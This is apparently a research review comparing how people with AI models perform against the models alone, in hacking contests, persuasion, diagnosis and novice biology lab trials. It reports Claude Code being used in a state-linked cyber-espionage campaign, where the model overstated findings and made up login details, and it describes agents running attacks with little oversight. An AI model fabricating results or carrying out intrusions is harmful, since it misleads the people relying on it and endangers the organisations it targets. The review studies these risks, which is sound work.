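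### Hacking challenges with an instant verdict

If misjudging output were the only reason people with a model do worse than the model alone, they should match it on tasks where they can check every answer immediately and with no effort. Hacking competitions come close to this. In a "capture the flag" contest, competitors break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. When they submit it, the organisers' system immediately tells them whether it is right.

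Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour contest at a university with 17 new challenges. They studied 41 of the 95 competitors, who could use a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models, the strongest being Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They then gave the same challenges to four AI agents, each running on three of these models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Two other combinations of agent and model would have come third and fifth.

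The shortfall persisted even though competitors could check output instantly, and chat records from 38 participants suggest several reasons. Competitors typically ran the assistant's suggested commands and reported the output back within a median of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after review. This isn't reckless on a practice system, because running a command is the easiest way to check it. But the output shows only whether that command worked, and someone can run a long series of working commands without getting closer to a solution. Competitors who knew little about hacking often got stuck this way on the harder challenges, after giving the assistant too little information at the start.

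Some of the weakest teams gave the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. They succeeded about 13% of the time when they did this, compared with 27% for novices overall. Competitors with more AI experience wrote better prompts and succeeded in 62% of their tasks. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting and missing context held people back more than the models' reasoning did.

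Even a person who checks AI output perfectly can do much worse than an agent working alone, because the agent can make more attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, and neither the person nor the agent ever accepts a wrong answer. An agent that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). A person who passes messages between the model and the computer, and manages five attempts in the same time, has a 41% chance.

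The contest is an imperfect comparison of assisted and model-alone scores. The ranking compared the agents with the leading teams in the whole event, whether or not those teams used the assistant. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and even then none of those running on Haiku 3.5, the smallest model, solved more than three of the 17. Human help improved the best agent's results. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed, gave it occasional hints and help, and solved two more, which would have put them first. They were experts on their own system and knew where it had failed, so an ordinary user might not do as well.

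### Trials that measure uplift in hacking

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute used the same kind of challenges, with several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots. Access to AI made no significant difference to most results. Almost nobody completed the two harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest challenge, completion rose with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background, but these estimates are uncertain.

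Novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. RAND interprets this as help with getting started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation, that was not enough to get them through the later steps. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later ran the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The participants had had eight hours, whereas Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

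This large gap doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, because the agent ran on models from 2026 and the people had used chatbots from 2025. Nobody has reported how the older models do alone on these challenges, or how novices do with the newer agent. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that the practice targets had no active defenders, so the results may not carry over to systems that have them.

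A larger dataset suggests that skill still matters when people work with agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest in which 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them, and the ratio was as high as 4.1 among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The company that ran the contest published the figures, and teams chose whether to use agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

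### When the model does its own checking

An agent that runs its own commands also sees the results, so it can correct many of its errors before a person sees them. The user then has fewer chances to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) describes a shift toward such agents in real attacks. Two years earlier, hackers mostly asked AI for help with particular problems. Over the past year, researchers have seen AI systems test for weaknesses and run commands themselves, sometimes thousands, with less human direction.

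In the best-documented case, operators' checking of AI output was still incomplete. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence of tasks, operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken the AI one to four hours.

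Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A false claim that login details work is exposed quickly when someone tries them, though on a live system each failure may alert the defenders. Someone has to know the subject or run a search to find out that a supposedly secret document is already public. Anthropic doesn't report how often these errors occurred, how long the operators spent on them, or how many they missed.

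Anthropic could see only what happened on its own systems, and outsiders have criticised its account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun accusing the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies". Anthropic's admission that Claude made things up is probably more reliable than its claims about Claude's autonomy, because the admission does not make the product look good.

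The operators in this case belonged to a well-resourced group, and novices may find it harder to validate AI output. In DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an experiment from the early days of chatbots, models helped novice hackers write working code faster, but the novices were ill-equipped to spot false or misleading output. Agents now do much of the checking that those novices had to do themselves. The remaining checks are mostly ones an agent can't settle by running something, such as whether a finding is important or whether a program has a flaw that nobody has tested for.

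### Fraud and persuasion

Someone who asks a model for a persuasive message can judge the result by reading it. A confident, fluent style is a poor sign that a medical answer is right, but in persuasion it is part of what the user wants, so her impression of the text is a better guide to its quality. The final test is still how the recipient responds.

That response is a noisy signal. A recipient who doesn't reply may have disbelieved the message, never opened it, or been busy, so the sender needs many replies to learn what works. Each message costs little, but every extra one adds to the risk that somebody reports the fraud. If a message names the wrong bank, the recipient can tell it is fake, but the sender may have no way of knowing that the bank was wrong.

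The strongest recent evidence concerns honest persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations between 6,923 people and either AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. This held even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

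The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it supplied and how fast. After coaching, experts matched an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This suggests that having a person read, edit and approve each message would remove much of the AI's advantage, even if every edit improved the text. The experiments did not test this, so the size of any loss is unknown.

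It is also unclear how far the results apply to fraud. The participants knew they were in a study, and nobody was trying to trick them out of their savings. The target of a real fraud can call the bank or talk to a suspicious relative, and a persuasive argument may not be enough to keep them convinced after that.

### Chemistry and biology

In laboratory work, often the only complete way to check a set of instructions is to follow them, so checking is as much work as the task itself. It may take days or weeks, and a disappointing result could be due to the instructions, the materials or the person's technique. A novice may not recognise a failure, since interpreting the result can require as much training as producing it.

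This changes both sides of the rule. Checking takes more work, and it is less likely to catch a particular error because a bad result doesn't show which step was wrong. An error found only at the end also wastes every step that followed it, and a long procedure has many places for errors. An experienced scientist can reduce the work and waste by spotting an implausible instruction before starting, or by testing one doubtful step separately. Someone without that experience mostly has to judge the text by how convincing it is.

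A chatbot can't do this checking for the user the way a coding agent can, because it has only the user's report to go on. If she describes a result wrongly, the model's diagnosis starts from her mistake. Legitimate researchers can ask a colleague or send a sample to a specialist laboratory. Anyone with a harmful purpose would reveal it by doing so, and therefore loses some of the easiest checks.

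Results in biology differ, perhaps partly because answering questions on a screen is different from working at a bench. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models worked on tasks at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

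## Training, feedback and interfaces that improve judgement of AI output

People using a model may do worse than the model alone partly because they have had little chance to learn when it is right. In most experiments, participants see a few dozen AI answers in one sitting and never find out which were correct. If that is the cause, practice and better interfaces could reduce the shortfall.

### What the older experiments suggest about learning

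Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Two researchers independently coded each paper for features that help or hinder learning, including whether participants saw the right answer after each case (outcome feedback), had practice trials or earned money for accuracy, and how many cases and sessions they completed. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 papers had conditions with feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 results.

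The table compares assisted scores with the better of human and AI, as in the original meta-analysis.

| Conditions | Number of results | Assisted score against the better of human and AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

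Overall, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The data favour models in which it makes a difference by only 2.4 to 1. Among conditions with explanations, the ratio is 21 to 1. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is, and perhaps learn which of its reasons to trust.

These are correlations between studies. None of the 74 papers varied feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. At least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from one paper by Bansal and colleagues. On its law school questions, people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to beat both. Berger and colleagues added each factor from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effect never changed. But this can't rule out differences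 between the studies that nobody coded.

The estimates could also be too low. Most papers report only an average over all cases, which hides any improvement during the session. In three datasets with results for each case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

### Feedback on outcomes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports an experiment that assigned feedback at random, which helps to show whether feedback makes people better at telling right advice from wrong or only changes how much advice they accept. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the first four conversations, the assistant either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always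 argued against a correct answer in which students had been 95% confident on average. The table shows how often students gave up that answer.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Students who got feedback learned which assistant to trust, but this didn't help them recognise a wrong answer from an assistant that was usually right. Students with feedback gave up their own correct answer more often than those without it (67% against 38%).

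An earlier experiment in the same series varied whether the assistant was right in the last conversation, this time on a question that students were unsure about. Even with feedback, the assistant persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore changed how much students accepted overall, which is useful when they don't know how good a model is. Four rounds may be too few to learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

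Chatbot users rarely get such prompt feedback. The consequences of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received AI recommendations but no feedback, and on average they did not change how they used the advice over time.

### Training in AI use

A course could teach people about a model's weaknesses before they rely on it, but there is little good evidence on whether this works. The Pakistani trials with doctors trained to use AI had no untrained group, so they can't show whether the training helped.

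*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who role-played the training of a language model with a control group. The role-players scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, and the control group scored 51.4. The role-players gained most on data literacy and on how to program AI, but did no better on the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. Understanding how a model learns may not help someone notice that a particular answer is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to assign training at random and then measure how often people accept right and wrong output.

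### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Another remedy is to have users commit to an answer before they see the model's, so that it can't shape their first impression. This is one of several methods, known as cognitive forcing, meant to stop users from accepting answers too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment that predates current chatbots, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations of the model's answers did. It helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

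People who accept fewer of a model's errors aren't necessarily better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that committing to an answer before seeing the model's leads people to correct 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also to reject 5 more of every 100 right ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, their score rises by 2.5 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5). If it is right 95% of the time, their score falls by 3.75 points.

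Trials with doctors suggest that the second case is a real concern. The kidney specialists answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, and nearly all of their shortfall came from rejecting correct suggestions. That trial had no group that saw the suggestions first. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to answer before or after consulting GPT-4, and those who answered first did no better.

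Committing to an answer first also offers little protection against a model that argues for its own. All the students who talked with GPT-4.5 had committed first, and many still abandoned a correct answer.

### Showing how confident the model is

Showing a model's confidence can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the confidence is higher for the right answers. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark as well as the colour-coded ratings. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only change how much doctors trust the model overall, while the ratings can help them tell sound recommendations from flawed ones.

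The 7.6-point gain is evidence that the two cues work together, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. The average over all six cases also doesn't show whether doctors got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or just rejected more of them, because either would have raised the average when half of the recommendations were wrong.

Showing people a model's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the model more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on the whole answer, or on the relations within an answer, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw the relation-level marks also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently relying on the display instead of checking. *PaperTrail*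 (2026) describes earlier experiments in which token-level cues reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

The format of the answer also affects people's judgement. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed best when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Showing people arguments for both answers has tended to help them when the model is wrong and hurt them when it is right.

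### Comparing several models

If models make different mistakes, their agreement is a sign that they are right. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and err independently. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single model.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each about someone's income, a defendant's chance of reoffending or the outcome of a speed date. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right exactly 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

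People with three AIs scored 73.7% on the income task, against 70.6% with one. The median score on the dating task was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Scores on the reoffending task did not differ significantly with one AI and with three. People did no better with five AIs than with three on any task, and when the five split three to two, their advice did not improve people's accuracy.

The next table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the majority's answer when they had first disagreed with it.

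| Task | Majority right, all agree | Majority right, two to one | Majority wrong, all agree | Majority wrong, two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Agreement between the AIs made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong, both when the AIs agreed and when they disagreed. Relying more on unanimous advice could still improve their decisions, because that advice is right more often. People need no skill in the subject to use agreement in this way.

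Tsuchiya and Baba chose programs that gave varied predictions. Chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

### Separating the roles of radiologist and AI

Another approach is to stop asking people to weigh a model's judgement against their own. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed this for radiology in a July 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three ways to divide the work:

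- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between them, for instance by letting the AI go first overnight and the radiologist go first when teaching.

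Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes an editorial's argument that combining the work of radiologists and AI can lead to automation neglect and automation bias. The editorial's main evidence is that AI assistance often fails to make radiologists more accurate. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the argument, since its best division of cases gave only a minority to radiologists who could see the AI's predictions. The Swedish breast-screening trial also partly divided the work, using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

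But assistance doesn't always fail, since that trial and the South Korean one found gains when radiologists also saw the AI's output. Separating the roles doesn't remove the problem of trust. A radiologist who reads an AI-prepared history has to trust that it left out nothing important. When the AI handles a case alone, nobody can catch its mistakes. In the English trial, the radiology report, but not the AI, marked the X-rays of 22 cancer patients as abnormal.

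Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in clinics to test the three models. They also want a new way to certify such systems, which they think no single agency can handle. Rajpurkar said "We're not there yet" when asked about AI that could manage routine cases as broadly as a senior trainee. He co-founded a company that makes radiology AI, so he may have a financial interest in the proposal.

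### Following the model every time

An individual user can hand over the whole judgement by copying the model's answer every time. Whether this is wise depends on how likely the model is to be right when the two disagree. For a question with two options, if the model is right with probability *p*, the person with probability *h*, and their errors are independent:

chance that the model is right when they disagree = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*h*]

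When an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 70% of the time, the model is right in 37% of those cases, so she should usually keep her answer. The figure rises to 69% with a model that is right 90% of the time, and to 92% with one that is right 98% of the time. To overrule that last model, she needs a specific reason, beyond her general competence, to think that the case is an exception.

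People override good AI advice too often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Even if they had answered correctly every time they rejected incorrect advice, they would have scored 11 percentage points lower than by copying the AI.

Copying a model's answers matches the model-alone score only if the user gets the same answers the model gives when tested alone. In the Oxford study of chatbot users, people often didn't get the same answers.

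Someone who always copies the model can never do better than it. The possible gain shrinks as models improve, since a person can add at most 2 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 98% of the time. But the model's remaining errors may include the most harmful ones. A user can limit this risk by copying the model on ordinary questions and checking its answer when a mistake would be serious.

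The most serious weakness of copying a model's answers is that the user won't notice if the model gets worse. A model that scores 98% on an exam may do much worse on an unusual case, or somebody may have deliberately biased it. The clinicians who diagnosed breathless patients became less accurate when they saw biased predictions, even though they were trying to judge each case.

Copying AI output may also erode the skills needed to notice such failures. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use models just to get answers may become worse at generating possible diagnoses and revising them with new information. Much of the support for this comes from opinion papers and surveys, so the size of the effect is unknown.

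Some people also refuse to defer to AI for reasons other than accuracy. One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, judging whether defendants would reoffend, wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility."

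## Novices using language models on biology tasks, at the desk and in the laboratory

A person without training in biology can copy a model's answer to a written question, but has to carry out its laboratory instructions by hand. Researchers have tested novices on both kinds of task, using models from 2025 or earlier. In the largest written trial, novices with models did much better than novices without them, but often worse than the models alone. In laboratories, novices with models did little better than novices who had only the internet.

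### A written trial with several models

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, recruited 57 people. They defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. At least one participant mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

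Ten of the 57 participants, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, switching between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one long coding task each, with or without models.

There were eight sets of tasks, six of written questions and two involving coding. The written sets covered virology, human pathogens, molecular biology, longer research problems, practical research skills (LAB-Bench), and very hard problems from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in four of the sets and up to 13 hours for the long virology task, the one on which people and models got different instructions.

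Everyone could search the web. People with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources. Every 30 minutes, participants gave their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100.

After statistical adjustment, novices without a model were right about 5% of the time and novices with models more than 17% of the time, or about three and a half times as often. The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds, which is larger here than the ratio of the percentages.

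The percentages are low partly because the scoring was strict. In the virology, pathogen and molecular biology sets, each question listed several statements, and an answer counted only if the person marked every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess is right about 3% of the time. On the virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, while novices without a model scored 5.1% and so may have been doing little better than guessing.

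Novices with models also beat experts who had web access but no model, by 27.7% to 22.2% on virology and by 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. But they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favours the novices in these comparisons.

Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. The exception was the long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models added little there because the researchers had already given everyone the most important paper.

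### How the novices compared with the models alone

Zhang and colleagues measured what the models could do alone on the written questions by giving them each question without worked examples. Some of their comparisons use the best model's score and others use the average across models. The paper doesn't label the 49.2% and 60.5% figures below, but the context indicates that they are the best model's scores.

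| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference for novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | −23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | −18.3 points |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model) | +17.1 points |

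Novices who trust the models completely can still score below the best one because they don't know which one it is. Suppose three models score 50%, 40% and 30%. Someone who copies a randomly chosen model on each question will score 40% on average, 10 points below the best model, despite never rejecting a correct answer. The models' average score is therefore a fairer standard than the best model's score for judging whether people used the output well. On human pathogens, novices did about as well as if they had copied a model at random.

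The average model also seems to have done better than the novices on molecular biology and LAB-Bench. Zhang and colleagues write that novices beat the average model on only two sets. Judging by their scores, it seems to have been three (Humanity's Last Exam, the long virology task and, narrowly, human pathogens), but neither count includes molecular biology or LAB-Bench. The gap between the novices and the average model must be smaller than the gap in the table.

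Novices gave the right answer on at most about 51% of the molecular biology questions that the best model got right, and on at most about 70% of the LAB-Bench questions it got right. These figures assume that novices never corrected the model's mistakes, and the shares are lower if they did. But novices may never have seen many of the best model's answers, since they often consulted a different model or worded the question differently.

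When a question is scored as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly, a little distrust can cause a large loss. Suppose a question has six statements and the model judges all of them correctly. A user who accepts nine out of ten of the model's judgments and overrules the rest will get the whole question right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), close to the 51% for molecular biology. So the novices could have followed the models most of the time and still lost about half of the models' right answers. This doesn't apply to LAB-Bench, where each question has one right option and the shortfall was smaller.

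Humanity's Last Exam is the only question set on which people beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the set had only 18 questions, with one participant for each, so the participants' score of 27.8% would mean five right answers and the best model's 21.1% about four. Participants also had up to four hours and access to the web. A few found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early.

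### How novices checked the models' answers

After each task, participants wrote notes on what they had done, and Zhang and colleagues had a language model mark which behaviours the notes described. By this count, 80.5% of the people with models had asked a model for the answer outright, but 83.1% had tried to verify a model's output and 51.9% had expressed doubt about which of several models to believe.

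Each figure counts people who described the behaviour at least once, so someone who looked up one fact in two months counts as having tried to verify. The figure doesn't show whether the check found anything. The percentages fit a group of 77 people, not 57 (64 out of 77 is 83.1%), so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

The notes show that these checks differed widely. One participant saw Claude accept a procedure that Gemini warned against, concluded that a single model's answer wasn't enough, and looked for evidence elsewhere. Another rarely felt stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers. A third asked the model that supplied the facts to double-check the answers. Only the first consulted anything independent of the models. The third participant's check would miss any mistake that the model makes consistently.

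When Zhang and colleagues asked what kind of help from the models was most useful, 35% of responses named explaining concepts and 25% named finding information. Only 12% named detecting errors.

The researchers nevertheless suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the models' benefit than explanations or research do. Using a statistical model, they estimate that access to language models made participants 37 percentage points more likely to describe correcting a major error, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. In the unadjusted counts, 16.9% of people with language models ever described doing so, compared with 10.3% of people without. This is weak support for the claim, because the interval is wide and the adjusted estimate is much larger than the unadjusted difference of 6.6 points.

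### Confidence and accuracy

Novices with models were more confident than novices without them at every point in the tasks. They had some reason to be, but they were still very overconfident. When they gave a confidence of 100, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models who gave the same rating.

Models improved calibration, because answers given with the same confidence were right more often. But people with models also gave confidence ratings near 100 much more often, so they may have felt sure of at least as many wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many such answers there were.

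The scoring could account for part of the overconfidence. Someone who is rightly 90% sure of each of six statements has only a 53% chance of getting all six right, but may still report 90% confidence in the whole answer. This can't explain all of the overconfidence, since a person who is certain of every statement should be certain of the whole answer.

The ratings don't show whether an answer came from a model or from the participant, so the overconfidence could have led participants to trust the model too much or too little.

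### What the written trial measured about trust

Zhang and colleagues measured participants' scores, their confidence ratings and, roughly, what they wrote about checking. They did not measure how often a participant saw a right answer and rejected it. They conjecture that poor reliance may partly explain the shortfall, and support this with earlier research by others, including the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

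Zhang and colleagues also write that novices who deferred more to the models did better. This would be the most direct evidence of underreliance in the trial, but they report neither the size of the difference nor its uncertainty. Even a strong association would not show that deferring caused the better results. People may defer more on questions where the model's answer is clear and its reasons are easy to follow, and models are probably right more often on those questions. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as highly deferential in general, which fits poorly with the idea that too little trust held them back.

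Another explanation they offer is that the novices failed to get the best answers out of the models, as happened in the Oxford study when chatbot users left out symptoms.

Researchers could use the trial's records to decide between these explanations. The platform logged everything participants asked the models except their Deep Research requests, and participants had to hand in the Deep Research reports. Researchers could count how often a right answer came up in a conversation and how often it reached the final submission, as Bean and colleagues did in the Oxford study. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a count.

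Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall on the written questions. In 89.6% of cases, the notes contained no sign that a participant had trouble getting past the models' safeguards. On the long virology task, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers tested them alone, which lowered the average model-alone score.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether novices can use a model's help to get results in the laboratory. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so they probably knew more biology than the first group in the written trial.

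The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models, which covered how to deal with made-up output. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions. They got goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

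The five tasks used harmless materials and simulated the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome measure was the share of people who completed the middle three tasks. The success rates for pipetting, joining DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA are calculated here from the differences and ratios the researchers report.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
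|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All of the middle three | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

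Four people with models and five without completed the middle three tasks. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that models more than double the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and a group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups of participants did far worse, mainly because joining DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than the pilot tests had suggested.

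The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). By this estimate, if 10% of novices would complete a task without a language model, about 14% would complete it with one. For the middle three tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). It is above 1, even though fewer people with language models completed all three, because the statistical model also uses the better results on other tasks. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

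Models helped more clearly with getting started and making progress. The researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of people with models than without completed each of 21 steps. People with models also took about six fewer days on average, and fewer attempts, to succeed in keeping cells alive. RAND found a similar pattern in its hacking trial, where novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge.

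### Wrong advice about materials

The trial gives some evidence that novices acted on wrong output. Joining DNA begins with desk work, in which participants analyse sequences and select the right pieces and chemicals, and the models often made mistakes in these steps. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people with only the internet, but they reached a correct request at about the same rate. If they could have told the models' good suggestions from the bad, their head start should have led to correct requests sooner as well.

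This evidence is indirect because the researchers don't report how often the models' suggestions were wrong, how often participants spotted a wrong one, or how often they rejected a right one. Some participants may have received a wrong list because they asked a vague question, and others may have noticed that a list looked odd but had no better alternative.

The researchers hypothesize that novices "may lack the foundational knowledge to recognize incorrect or incomplete responses", while experts can evaluate what a model suggests. The trial included no experts, so it can't test this comparison.

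Between the second and the eighth week, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the drop in trust among people with models to the models' limitations, not to the difficulty of the work.

It is unclear whether this loss of trust helped or hurt, because a general rating of helpfulness doesn't show which advice people stopped trusting. More scepticism about the models' sequence analysis would have improved people's judgement, since the models were weak there, but dismissing the step-by-step instructions for growing cells would have hurt, since those seem to have been useful.

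Among people with models, neither how much text they exchanged with the models nor how many images they uploaded significantly predicted success at keeping cells alive. The interval for the amount of text is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though the models could interpret photographs.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that shows more closely how novices and a model interact in the laboratory. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, each had to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT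 with the o1 model, and five had only the internet.

| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
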